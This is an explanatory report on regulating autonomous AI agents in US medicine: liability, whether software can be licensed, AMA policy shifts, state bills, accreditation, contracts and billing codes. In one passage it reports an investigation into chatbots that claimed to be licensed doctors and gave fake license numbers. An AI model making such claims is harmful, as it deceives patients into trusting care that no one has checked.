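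The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license doctors, issued AI principles in 2024. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, understood them to make physicians solely liable for harm from AI tools. He told Law360 that the AMA instead favored shared liability, with responsibility going to whoever is best positioned to mitigate the harm. Cohen, who has no stake in the AMA's position, told Law360 that the boards' emphasis on physicians surprised him. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly, and pointed to developers as well.

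Other groups in health care also want someone else to be responsible. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals can't see inside the systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hilbert, whose view is closer to Cohen's, holds that different parties are responsible in different cases and that the end user can't be responsible for all of them.

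However, the argument from control justifies less protection than the AMA has asked for. It supports protecting a doctor who never saw the renewal or who saw a screen with the wrong kidney result, but not one who had the right result in view and clicked anyway. "Used as intended" is a poor way to tell these doctors apart because the developer decides what the intended use is. If the manual requires doctors to verify every laboratory value independently, any doctor who misses an error has departed from the intended use and loses the protection. If the manual requires only a click, a doctor who clicks through 60 renewals without reading them stays protected. A better law would base protection on whether the doctor had the correct information and a realistic amount of time to act on it.

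Liability also gives doctors a reason to check an agent's work. The physicians in the simulated inbox study missed most of the errors, even though they could have been sued for them in real life. They might check less carefully if the law protected them. Patients would also lose if one statute protected doctors before another required developers to carry insurance, so a legislature that adopts the AMA's proposals should adopt those two together.

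The AMA's argument can also work against its members. If legislatures put AI tools under the treating physician's direction, as the House of Delegates wants, doctors will choose which patients an agent may handle and set limits on what it does. Because doctors would then control more of what agents do, by the AMA's reasoning they should bear more liability when an agent working within those limits harms someone.

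## Whether an AI agent can be licensed to practice medicine

Lawsuits compensate patients after an injury. A state can protect future patients by revoking a dangerous doctor's license, which forces the doctor to stop practicing even if nobody has sued. An AI agent has no license to revoke. If it does work that a person would need a license to do, the state has to decide whether software may do that work at all, and who can stop it if it does the work badly.

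### What a medical license does

Each state allows only licensed people to practice medicine, and most states define that practice broadly. Virginia's definition covers preventing, diagnosing and treating human ailments "by any means or method," according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. An agent that renews a lisinopril prescription is treating high blood pressure, so it seems to be practicing medicine under this definition.

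Whether an AI agent needs a license may depend on the word "person." In *Unlicensed Practice of Medicine*, Karinen, who directs the Washington Medical Commission, explains that "no person" may practice medicine in Washington State without a license, and counts at least 15 exemptions. Since an agent isn't a person in law, a developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply to software. The commission, which is the state's medical board, could reply that a company is a legal person and that the developer is practicing medicine through its software. Many states also bar companies not owned by doctors from practicing medicine, so the developer might not be able to solve the problem by applying for a license itself.

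A license also puts a doctor under supervision for a whole career. The Washington State Legislature made the commission responsible for doctors' qualifications, standards of practice, continuing competence and discipline.

Licensing benefits patients because they can look a doctor up. The Altoona Mirror's *Information doesn't make a bot a doc* (2026), a Pennsylvania newspaper editorial, cites an investigation by the news outlet Spotlight PA into chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors. Some gave fake license numbers. These false claims are dangerous because patients reasonably take a license number to mean that somebody has checked the doctor.

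### What a board could do with software

Some of a board's work would carry over to an agent more easily than the rest.

| What boards do with doctors | What they might do with an agent |
|---|---|
| Require exams before entry | Set the same exams, plus simulated cases |
| Require supervised training | Have clinicians review its first cases |
| Renew the license every few years | Retest it every year and after each major update |
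| Investigate complaints | Read its logs and question the developer |
| Suspend or revoke the license | Order clinics to switch it off |
| Check honesty and character | Vet the people who run the company |

Licensing exams are easy to give to an AI agent, but a pass would be weaker evidence of competence than it is for a person. An exam covers only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners assume that people who pass also have abilities it doesn't test. A person who can explain on paper why lisinopril is dangerous in pregnancy will almost certainly react when a visibly pregnant patient asks for a refill. Software can give the same written answer and then miss a pregnancy that another clinic recorded in a scanned letter.

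License renewal might work better for agents than for doctors, because a board could retest an agent on 3,000 cases overnight but couldn't expect a doctor to work through that many every year. But the board would have to decide when an updated agent is still the same licensee, since a company could replace the model it tested and keep the product's name.

Discipline is much harder. When a board suspends a doctor who has 2,000 patients, other doctors can usually take them on. If an agent works in 400 practices of that size, suspending it interrupts care for 800,000 people at once. A board might hesitate to do that, and the agent would keep making its mistake in the meantime. Hayadan's *A new proposal*, a popular account of Harvard physician David Blumenthal's plan to test AI as if it were a doctor, stresses the same difference in scale.

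The threat of losing their license also makes doctors careful, because losing it would end their careers. An agent has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that made it. Medical boards have little experience of investigating software companies, and a large company can afford a fine that would ruin a doctor.

### The AMA's position from March to November

On March 18, 2026, the AMA received Roxanne Tyroch's resolution for a model law against substituting AI for physicians. Tyroch asked for a second model law that would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to get independent licenses. Only states can issue medical licenses, but the Federation co-owns the exam that doctors take to get one, so it could help AI get licensed by letting software take the exam officially.

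Tyroch's proposal reached the House of Delegates in June as Resolution 246, along with two others on the same subject. A reference committee, which hears testimony and recommends a text to the full House, combined the three resolutions. The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) shows how much the text then changed.

| Text | On AI that acts independently | On licensing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
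| Resolution 238 | Seek laws against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool | Nothing | Replaced |
| Resolution 246 | Write model laws against AI as a substitute for physicians | Stop the Federation from enabling independent licenses | Replaced |
| Resolution 249 | Require direct physician supervision | Have an appropriate body regulate and license it | Replaced |
| Committee's version | Seek the ban in Resolution 238 | Study the licensing of autonomous AI | Amended |
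| Final version | Seek laws that set five conditions | Study the licensing of autonomous and semiautonomous AI | Adopted |

In June the delegates adopted neither the proposed ban nor the proposal in Resolution 249 that autonomous AI should have a license. The final version keeps the title "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence," but its text sets conditions for such tools instead of banning them. The first condition, that the treating physician must direct the tool, would exclude much of what the ban would have, but it leaves room for an agent that acts alone within limits set by that physician.

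The delegates gave different kinds of reasons, according to the MedPage Today report in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, wanted a clear policy immediately. She described an AI program that diagnosed diabetes after mistaking a patient's hemoglobin of 11.2 for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. A hemoglobin of 11.2 suggests mild anemia. Leanna Knight, a resident physician, argued that efficiency can't replace the humanity of being someone's doctor, and feared that poor communities would get algorithms while others got physicians. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, wanted more study before any vote.

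The AMA took a firmer line in August, when it wrote to the Washington Medical Commission, which was considering a formal statement that AI cannot hold a medical license. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) reports that its chief executive, John Whyte, supported the statement as a "straightforward and natural reading of the law." His claim was about what Washington's law already means. The same month, the AMA published its framework on the physician's role. Under that framework, according to Axios's summary, doctors must remain central to patient care.

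Bruce reports that the October framework on agents raised the issue of licensing again, but Vaidya's summary gives no rule about who or what may hold a license. In November, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

One can read the November policy narrowly or broadly. Under the narrow reading, agents could not hold a doctor's license, but states could still create a lesser permit for software that renews prescriptions. This reading depends on the words "as a physician" in the title of the AMA's article about the policy. The AMA's press release better fits the broad reading. It distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from "the practice of medicine," which implies that an agent may not practice medicine under any kind of permit.

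The choice between the two readings affects whether insurers should pay for an agent. Under an older AMA policy reprinted in Tyroch's resolution, insurers should pay for AI only if it complies with state medical practice and licensure laws. If a state decided that an agent was practicing medicine, and no license existed for it, insurers following that policy would not pay for it.

The AMA's internal organization may help explain why the October framework and the November policy fit together awkwardly. In 2024, delegates voted 60% to 40% against a new council on digital health and AI and chose a task force to study the idea, as Lorenzoni (2026) recounts in *Planning for the results of the Digital Health and AI Taskforce Report*, a resolution proposed for the June meeting. The AMA then created its Center for Digital Health and AI, which has no direct connection to policymaking by the House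 of Delegates. Lorenzoni complains that the AMA has announced positions through the Center that neither the House nor any of its councils had reviewed.

### The case for a license

Some health-policy scholars want the opposite of what the AMA adopted in November. In 2025, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues proposed licensing AI much as states license advanced practitioners, such as nurse practitioners. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called this a "clever thought experiment" that could replace or complement FDA clearance.

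In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a federal scheme for licensing AI agents in *JAMA*. The article's opening, reproduced in Hodges's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), defines autonomous clinical AI as agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. These agents are at A3 or above on Liu and Liu's scale.

Bergman explained the scheme to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would first take all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate, whereas a human only has to pass. It would then work in the center under supervision, like a doctor in residency, while clinicians reviewed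 a set number of its cases.

An agent that did well enough would get a license for particular tasks in that setting. The license would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout. The agent might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, and would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope.

A chart in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* extends the comparison with doctors. Accredited "implementation centers" would provide the AI's equivalent of a residency. A hospital committee would then decide which licensed tasks the agent could do there, just as a hospital decides which operations a licensed surgeon may perform. The committee could also switch the agent off if its results fell below a set threshold.

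The main argument for licensing AI agents is that supervised AI can't replace a missing doctor. If checking an agent's work takes a fifth as long as doing it, one doctor can cover five times as many patients, but a clinic with no doctor gains nothing because no one is there to check the work. Bergman adds that having the remaining clinicians see more patients may worsen burnout. He concludes that only agents working with little or no supervision can fill a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians.

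Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services. Developers' fees would fund it, and bodies that already accredit hospitals and train doctors would help set its tests. States would have to accept its certification but would still control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Bressman also wants one national approach, because he expects differing state rules to serve patients and developers badly, but he is open to giving the job to the FDA instead.

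Licensing an AI model for a specific use in a specific setting makes more sense than approving the model once. Bergman notes that the White House's executive order on powerful AI models deals with the models themselves, while the risk to patients depends on where and how a clinic uses them.

The exam requirement would accomplish less, because language models already do very well on tests of this kind. It would exclude few serious candidates, so most of the dangerous ones would have to be caught during the supervised period. The chance of catching them would depend on the number of cases. An agent that harmed one patient in 1,000 would get through 250 cases without a harmful error about 78% of the time.

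The Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the 2025 editorial, names two further obstacles: deciding who is responsible for a licensed AI, and finding regulators with enough expertise. Bergman's proposal deals better with the need for expertise, because one federal office could hire specialists that 50 state boards could not. He would give the health system that deploys the agent real responsibility for it, but a rural center without doctors is poorly equipped to take that on.

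A state that does not license AI agents can give them more freedom than a state that licenses them strictly. In Bergman's own example of a license, the AI may not prescribe without a clinician. Utah has no such license, yet its agreement with Doctronic eventually lets an agent renew prescriptions before any physician reviews them.

### Bills to let AI prescribe, or to stop it

Federal drug law requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would widen that category to include AI that has FDA authorization and the state's permission to prescribe. The bill would remove a federal obstacle without forcing any state to accept AI prescribers.

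States have been much more active than Congress. Penn LDI counts more than 250 state bills under consideration that affect AI in health care. The Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports hundreds since 2024, on subjects such as clinicians' oversight of AI decisions and disclosure to patients. Few states have directly addressed whether an agent may practice medicine.

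| Measure | Effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 238, in Congress | Would let AI prescribe where a state permits it | Introduced in 2025 but not passed |
| AI Medical Services Act, from the Cicero Institute | Offers states a text for authorizing an autonomous AI provider | A model bill with no legal force |
| Washington Medical Commission's statement | Would declare that AI cannot hold a medical license | Proposed, and before the commission in August |
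| Illinois law on therapy | Bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions | In force since August 2025 |
| California law on medical titles | Bars AI products from implying that they hold a health-care license | In force since January 2026 |

H.R. 238 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, few patients would notice a difference until states wrote their own rules. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, has offered states a starting point for those rules.

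Labor unions are among the opponents. *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents teachers and some health workers, objects to a bill that would create a path for AI systems to replace licensed professionals. In it, Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, says that AI has no place in medical decisions. His view goes well beyond the AMA's position because it would rule out even a tool that advises a doctor.

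The Illinois law shows that a legislature can forbid an activity without discussing licenses for software. It reserves therapy to licensed people but lets them use AI for administrative work. A similar law for prescribing could let an agent prepare a renewal but require a human to send it, which would fix the boundary at A2 for every drug. That would be simple to enforce, but it would treat lisinopril for a stable patient the same as a new blood thinner prescription.

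### The state medical boards

The Federation of State Medical Boards has not asked for power to license AI. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it takes the view that boards regulate doctors, not the tools doctors use. It warns boards against overreach and holds physicians ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm.

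Under that guidance, boards should scrutinize a tool more closely the more its work resembles the practice of medicine. A doctor may use a system whose reasoning nobody can fully trace, but must be able to offer a reasonable interpretation of its advice and explain why following it met the standard of care. A doctor who fails to apply human judgment to "any output of AI" violates a professional duty.

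That last rule is hard to apply to agents. At A2, a doctor who reads each renewal before approving it has complied. At A3, the agent sends the renewal and no human judges it, so a strict board could discipline the doctor who turned the agent on. A lenient board could decide that the doctor exercised judgment when setting the limits. The Federation adopted the guidance in April 2024, before clinics used agents in this way, and each state's board can interpret its own law differently.

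Most pressure on the Federation has been to oppose such agents. In Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), dated July 30, 11 organizations urged it to get state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone has reviewed whether they are legal and safe. The Oregon Medical Board, by contrast, expects AI to improve care in its *Artificial Augmented Intelligence*, but will still hold its licensees responsible for the care they provide.

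Washington's draft rules show where the AMA and the boards disagree. Alongside the statement on licenses, the commission proposed a policy that would let AI inform a physician but not diagnose, treat or prescribe by itself. The AMA praised that part but objected to another that would make the physician fully responsible for the AI's errors, even if an employer had required the physician to use it.

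The AMA's two positions leave a regulatory gap. Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use an agent, an overnight update breaks it, and it renews a prescription at the wrong dose. On the AMA's view, the medical board shouldn't hold the doctor fully accountable. The board can't discipline the agent, which has no license, and it usually has no power over the developer. A court may make the developer pay the patient, but that takes years and doesn't stop the agent from working in the meantime. Somebody needs the power to stop the agent quickly, and the office that Bergman proposes would have it. The AMA's wish to protect doctors is therefore an argument for regulating agents roughly as the AMA's opponents suggest.

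### If authority is earned, why refuse the license?

The October framework makes clinical authority depend on evidence, but the November policy denies an agent a physician's license however good its evidence is. An agent that completed 100,000 renewals with fewer errors than any doctor in the state would still be ineligible under the policy.

The AMA's best answer is that authority to do a task differs from a license. Medical assistants, who take blood pressure and give injections in doctors' offices, don't hold medical licenses. Over time, a doctor may come to trust a good assistant with routine refills under written rules, but the assistant still works under the doctor's authority, and the doctor can take the task back. An agent could earn the same kind of trust with a good record of renewing lisinopril, but that record would not be evidence that it can do everything else a medical license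 covers, from treating acne to surgery.

Another objection to licensing is that an AI agent can't answer for its mistakes. A licensed doctor can explain a decision to a board, apologize to a family and lose a career. On this view, better test results wouldn't justify a license, because they wouldn't give an agent any of these abilities.

The best reply also uses the example of the medical assistant, who can go to medical school, pass the exams and apply for a license if she wants to work independently. The state will then judge her on what she can show. The November policy permanently closes that route to software. The AMA also asks for far more evidence from agents than states ask from new doctors, who don't have to complete 3,000 cases in a row without a harmful error. A higher standard for agents is fair because one flaw can injure patients in hundreds of clinics at once, but an agent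 could still meet such a standard.

States can also hold organizations accountable. They already license hospitals, pharmacies and laboratories, and can inspect, fine or close them. Without classifying an agent as a doctor, a state could give a developer a permit to run one that renews prescriptions for 20 named drugs for stable adults. The permit would require the developer to carry insurance, keep the agent's logs and name a physician who answers to the board.

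The AMA would probably object that such a permit puts a company in charge of medical decisions. In June, its delegates voted to support a federal law barring companies and other lay owners from directing physicians' clinical judgment. This is a better reason to refuse the permit regardless of the evidence, since a company could put profit first even with very accurate software. It might, for example, tune the agent to approve more renewals because each one earns a fee. But a permit could also require independent physicians to set the agent's clinical rules, which would meet most of the objection.

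Knight's argument about humanity doesn't depend on accuracy either. It is persuasive for a patient who has just learned that she has cancer, but weaker for a stable patient who wants a routine refill and would otherwise exchange two messages with her clinic. Knight's other worry, that poor communities will get agents in place of doctors, is more serious. Whether licensing agents would make this problem worse depends on whether those patients would otherwise have seen a doctor or nobody.

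The AMA's answer is therefore convincing for a full physician's license, which no agent's record could justify. It is much less convincing against a narrow permit that makes a company responsible for the agent. If the November policy also rules out such permits, an agent can earn some authority, but never enough to practice without a physician's direction.

The AMA applies the same limit to people. In June, the delegates also kept a policy against letting advanced practice nurses in the Department of Veterans Affairs work independently of physicians. Those nurses have licenses, clinical training and professional boards that can discipline them, so the objection about accountability doesn't apply to them. The AMA would probably also oppose letting an AI agent practice independently, even if the agent had an excellent record and a fully accountable owner.

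## How far the framework can change what hospitals and developers do

The AMA can oppose licensing AI agents, but it has no power to stop a hospital from using one, fine a developer, or suspend a doctor who lets an untested agent renew prescriptions. Many US physicians aren't AMA members. The October framework will affect patients only if someone with direct power over their clinics adopts it.

### Hospital policies and medical-staff rules

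A hospital could act soonest, through the organized medical staff its doctors belong to. The staff writes its own bylaws and, with the governing board's approval, decides which doctors may do which procedures. It could adopt a rule that no agent acts alone until a committee has seen how it performed in a silent test on the hospital's own patients. A doctor who ignored the rule could lose the right to practice there.

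The AMA has already published instructions for organizing this kind of work. In 2025 it released a toolkit called "Governance for Augmented Intelligence," which it wrote with the consultancy Manatt Health. Justice (2025), in *To implement health AI, first decide who’s accountable*, lists its eight steps, which amount to the following:

1. Make named executives accountable for AI.
2. Form a working group to set priorities and processes.
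3. Review the organization's existing policies.
4. Write policies for AI.
5. Decide how staff propose projects and how the organization evaluates vendors.
6. Update the usual planning and rollout procedures.
7. Set up oversight and monitoring.
8. Get the organization ready to use the tools.

The AMA also recommends three tiers of governance. For the prescription agent, primary care doctors and nurses would describe a safe renewal, an advisory council would review the product, and an executive would be accountable for the result.

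The toolkit specifies the minimum a hospital's AI policy should contain. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*, this includes permitted and prohibited uses, rules on transparency and on how long to keep information, and training for everyone who uses AI. One prohibited use is entering patients' health information into a public AI tool. The permitted uses include drafting marketing materials and research summaries.

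Those are jobs for a chatbot, so a hospital could complete all eight steps and still have no rule on whether an agent may send a renewal overnight. The October framework could fill that gap. Its four questions would fit into step five, before the hospital buys anything, and its requirement for continued performance into step seven.

Large health systems already have committees that could ask the questions. *New AMA Guidance on AI Adoption and Governance Is Essential for CMOs* (Cheney, 2025) reports that at Providence, the chief data officer leads a group on AI guardrails, the chief information security officer leads a committee on protecting information, and the chief ethicist leads a data ethics council. Each kind of risk therefore goes to someone who understands it. But an agent that gets a dose wrong has made a clinical error, so a hospital that copied this structure would also have to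 decide which doctor can order an agent switched off.

UCHealth, in Colorado, has set a limit specifically for AI agents. Its chief medical and innovation officer, Richard Zane, says in Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), a repost of a Becker's article, that AI may recommend treatment and prepare orders but that a clinician must click "accept." That is level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. UCHealth had therefore made its decision about permitted tasks at least six months before the AMA raised the question.

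Both examples predate the October framework, so neither shows a hospital following it. Written policies also have limited reach. Healthcare Dive cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organizations were handling AI governance.

### Accreditation

An accreditor could require thousands of hospitals at once to provide evidence before an agent acts alone. The Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit, inspects hospitals against its own standards, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as a sign that a hospital meets federal conditions for payment. Hospitals can choose another accreditor or a state inspection instead, but most would find such a Joint Commission standard hard to ignore.

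No such standard exists yet, but in June 2025 the Joint Commission partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible health AI. The partners aimed to spread good practice to more than 80% of US health-care organizations (Joint Commission, 2025).

The Joint Commission and CHAI published their first guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, that September. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements in it: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training.

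Some of the advice is concrete. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, summarizes the advice on bias, which is to request the vendor's bias data, test the tool on local data, and audit it regularly. Hospitals should also report AI safety events confidentially to an independent body. A body that collected reports from 400 clinics could notice a pattern of missed pregnancies, even if each clinic saw only one and thought it was bad luck.

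In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification, priced by an organization's type and size. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and training. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, became the first to earn it. Healthcare Dive reports that the process took three weeks, but the system had been using its internal rules for four years. The system checks every proposed tool against seven "governance pillars" before it reaches patients. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) adds that staff receive AI training specific to their roles and that patients can ask their care team how AI supports their care.

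The Joint Commission's certificate applies to the organization. The Commission does not validate individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore run an agent that harms one patient in 200, at least until the hospital's monitoring caught the problem. The AMA's principle concerns the agent's record, which the certificate doesn't measure.

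A hospital can skip the Joint Commission's AI certification without losing its accreditation. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding. According to the National Law Review, however, the guidance is likely to inform future accreditation. The AMA helped found the Joint Commission in 1951, but the certification draws on CHAI's playbooks and came out four months before the AMA's framework. The AMA's principle would reach hospitals through the Joint Commission only if it revised its standards.

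### What CHAI asks of agents

CHAI published a guide to agents in July 2026, and it is much more technical than the accounts of the AMA's framework. CHAI (2026) describes several of its recommendations:

- An authenticated person should approve an agent's output before it enters the patient's record, and the record should show what the agent added or changed.
- Limits on how a patient's data may be used should travel with the data, so that a second agent refuses work the patient never agreed to.
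- A voice agent that hears a sign of a medical emergency should always pass the call to a person, and no one should tune that behavior to save time or money.
- Developers should ask clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, and then ask what the agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't.

Read literally, the first recommendation is stricter than the AMA's principle. An agent that renews lisinopril has to record the renewal, so a person would have to approve at least that record each time, however well the agent had performed in the past. The clinic could let the agent send the prescription first and have a nurse approve the record later, but that would defeat much of the purpose.

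CHAI also advises against using agents where simpler software would be enough. The clinic could write a fixed rule that renews lisinopril for adults under 75 who have had a normal potassium result in the past year and are not pregnant. The rule would still fail if the record was wrong, but it would fail the same way every time, and a pharmacist could read it in a minute.

For work that does need an agent, there may be no single correct sequence of steps to test against. CHAI's *Agentic AI*, which sets out its testing framework, recommends having experts review the steps an agent proposes or comparing them with a set of acceptable plans. An agent could check for pregnancy and potassium in either order and pass, but one that skipped the pregnancy check would fail even if the patient turned out not to be pregnant. The AMA's principle needs this kind of test, since a hospital can't ask for evidence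 without some way of producing it.

The main documents differ in who wrote them and how much they demand.

| Document | Who wrote it | What it asks for | If a hospital ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA framework, October 2026 | A physicians' association | Evidence before clinical authority, and answers to four questions | No direct penalty |
| Joint guidance, September 2025 | The Joint Commission and CHAI | Governance, local testing and monitoring for all AI tools | No direct penalty, though accreditors may later expect it |
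| Certification, June 2026 | The Joint Commission, using CHAI's playbooks | Proof that the organization manages AI responsibly | No certificate |
| Guide to agents, July 2026 | A CHAI work group | Human approval, traceable actions and tests of an agent's plans | No direct penalty |

The leads of the work group for CHAI's guide came from eight companies, including Elsevier and Innovaccer, and from Duke University. Companies know how agents fail in daily use, but they also have products to sell, so a hospital should read the guide as carefully as it would one from a physicians' association.

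Neither document will help with agents that a hospital doesn't know it has. CHAI reports that staff at one health system could build agents with approved low-code tools, which require little programming. The health system found about three times as many of these agents as uses that had passed formal review.

### Purchasing contracts

Hospitals can also write the AMA's principle into contracts, which bind developers as well. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) calls private contracting a leading way to govern AI, but mostly describes how it disadvantages the buyer. Developers' standard terms may disclaim liability and make the hospital responsible for monitoring the product and training clinicians to use it.

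A hospital with enough bargaining power can reverse some of that. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should ask how a vendor validated its tool and checked it for bias, and whether the vendor can validate it locally. The law firm Baker Donelson's guide, *AI Governance in Health Care*, recommends requiring notice of updates and the ability to pause a product or return to an earlier version.

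For the lisinopril agent, a contract could say that the clinic pays the full price only after 3,000 silent cases without a harmful error, and that every major update returns the agent to A2. The developer would lose money by selling an agent before it had the evidence. A two-doctor practice can't negotiate terms like that, since the developer would rather lose the sale. But if several large health systems insisted on the same terms, the developer might find it easier to offer them to everyone. No public contract is known to cite the October framework, though hospitals rarely publish such contracts.

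### Legislatures and courts

A state legislature could require what the AMA only recommends. The AMA writes model bills, lobbies, and supplies expertise to state medical societies. For example, Kimberly Horvath, an AMA attorney, spoke at the first of the Minnesota task force's five meetings, and Shannon Curtis, from the AMA's federal affairs staff, spoke about transparency at the second. The task force then wrote recommendations to guide the state society's work on legislation.

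That was before October, so the AMA's staff were presenting its older positions. States are considering hundreds of health AI bills, so the staff now have plenty of chances to promote the newer positions. But "Agents must earn clinical authority" is too vague for a statute. A legislator would have to specify who judges the evidence and what happens to a clinic that has none.

Courts might use the framework even if no legislature makes it law. In *Darling*, a case about a football player's broken leg, the Illinois Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of how a hospital should behave, though these documents did not settle the case by themselves. Courts in most states treat professional guidance in much the same way, and it is often introduced through an expert witness who relies on it.

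If the man who bled after his clinic's agent renewed the wrong dose of rivaroxaban went to trial, his expert could cite the AMA's principle and testify that a careful clinic would have wanted evidence before letting the agent act. The clinic's expert could answer that the clinic had some evidence, a vendor's study. The joint guidance would be more useful to the man because it advises a specific step, testing on local data, and the court could determine whether the clinic had taken it.

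Baker Donelson calls the partnership between CHAI and the Joint Commission "a new standard of care," which seems premature for a voluntary program that issued its first certificate only a few months ago. But the firm is right that validation reports, training logs and incident reports can show that a hospital took reasonable care. They can also show that it didn't, for example if the hospital recorded a rising error rate in March and left the agent running until June.

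Malpractice cases take years, so the October framework has not had time to influence a verdict. If it eventually influences verdicts, some of the defendants will be AMA members who own their practices and never read the framework.

### Billing codes

The AMA has more control over billing than over anything else in this field. It owns the CPT codes, and federal rules make them the standard in electronic claims for doctors' services. Hospitals, insurers and software companies therefore need licenses to use them. The AMA earns more from royalties, largely on these codes, than from its members' dues.

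An editorial panel convened by the AMA decides which services get a billing code. Before granting a permanent code, the panel generally expects that many physicians or other qualified professionals already provide the service, that published evidence shows it works, and that the FDA has cleared it if the law requires clearance. The autonomous eye test already has a permanent code.

So the panel already applies something like the October principle, and it can refuse an applicant. A developer that wanted a permanent code for prescription renewals by an AI agent would need published studies. It might struggle to show that many professionals provide the service, because the service is designed to work without them. The panel could also ask for silent testing or a trial. It has not announced any change in response to the framework.

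A billing code still doesn't guarantee payment. Medicare and private insurers decide what to cover, and Medicare can create its own codes. It is also testing payments for digital tools based on patients' results, in a program called ACCESS that Baker Donelson mentions. A clinic that receives a fixed monthly sum for each patient can use an agent without billing for each renewal, and a company such as Doctronic can charge patients directly. The AMA therefore has the most influence over agents used in ordinary, insured medical practices, where a doctor is usually available anyway.

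### Reactions and the AMA's own interests

Few named reactions to the October framework are on record outside the trade press. In that coverage, Vaidya described the AMA as "doubling down" on physicians' central role in developing and using the technology. Hospitals and developers had little reason to object publicly, because the framework doesn't require anything of them.

The AMA's August framework on the physician's role drew a clearer response. A clinician writing for Advisory Board compared it with the *JAMA* article that argued for autonomous AI, called them two credible sources with opposite conclusions, and sided mostly with the AMA. The writer argued that AI can offer suggestions but the clinician "owns the decision," and that the *JAMA* article failed to count clinicians' intuition as a useful signal.

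Critics of the AMA's general position argue that it protects physicians' work at the expense of patients who can't get an appointment. Bergman's argument for licensing agents leads to a similar criticism, since an agent that a physician must direct doesn't help a clinic that has no physician. Patients in that clinic go without care whether the AMA wants to protect them or its members' incomes.

There is reason to ask about the AMA's motives, though, because an agent that treats patients alone would compete with its members. The AMA has campaigned for years against state bills that would let nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others do more without a physician. Those bills would also give its members more competition. The AMA argues that physicians have much more training and that patients are safer when a physician leads the team.

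The AMA replies that patients need someone to be accountable. When it announced its liability framework, it said that clear accountability would protect patients and support "trustworthy, responsible innovation." Its chief executive, John Whyte, has also acknowledged in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI is ‘happening now’: AMA CEO* that overregulation would reduce action, while too little regulation could expose patients to harm in a "Wild Wild West."

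The AMA has mixed financial interests in clinical AI. It earns income from CPT billing codes, which gives it a reason to welcome AI services that clinics bill for with CPT. Its members would lose little income to an agent that renews lisinopril, because that work is often unpaid, but they stand to lose more to one that prescribes acne treatment, because those patients would otherwise come in for a paid visit.

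That difference suggests a way to check whether the AMA applies its principle fairly. If it asks for about the same evidence for paid and unpaid tasks with similar risks, safety is a believable explanation. If it accepts a month of silent testing for unpaid renewals but demands a long trial for an equally safe task that doctors bill for, the critics will have a good case. This check isn't possible yet because the AMA hasn't published evidence requirements for particular tasks.
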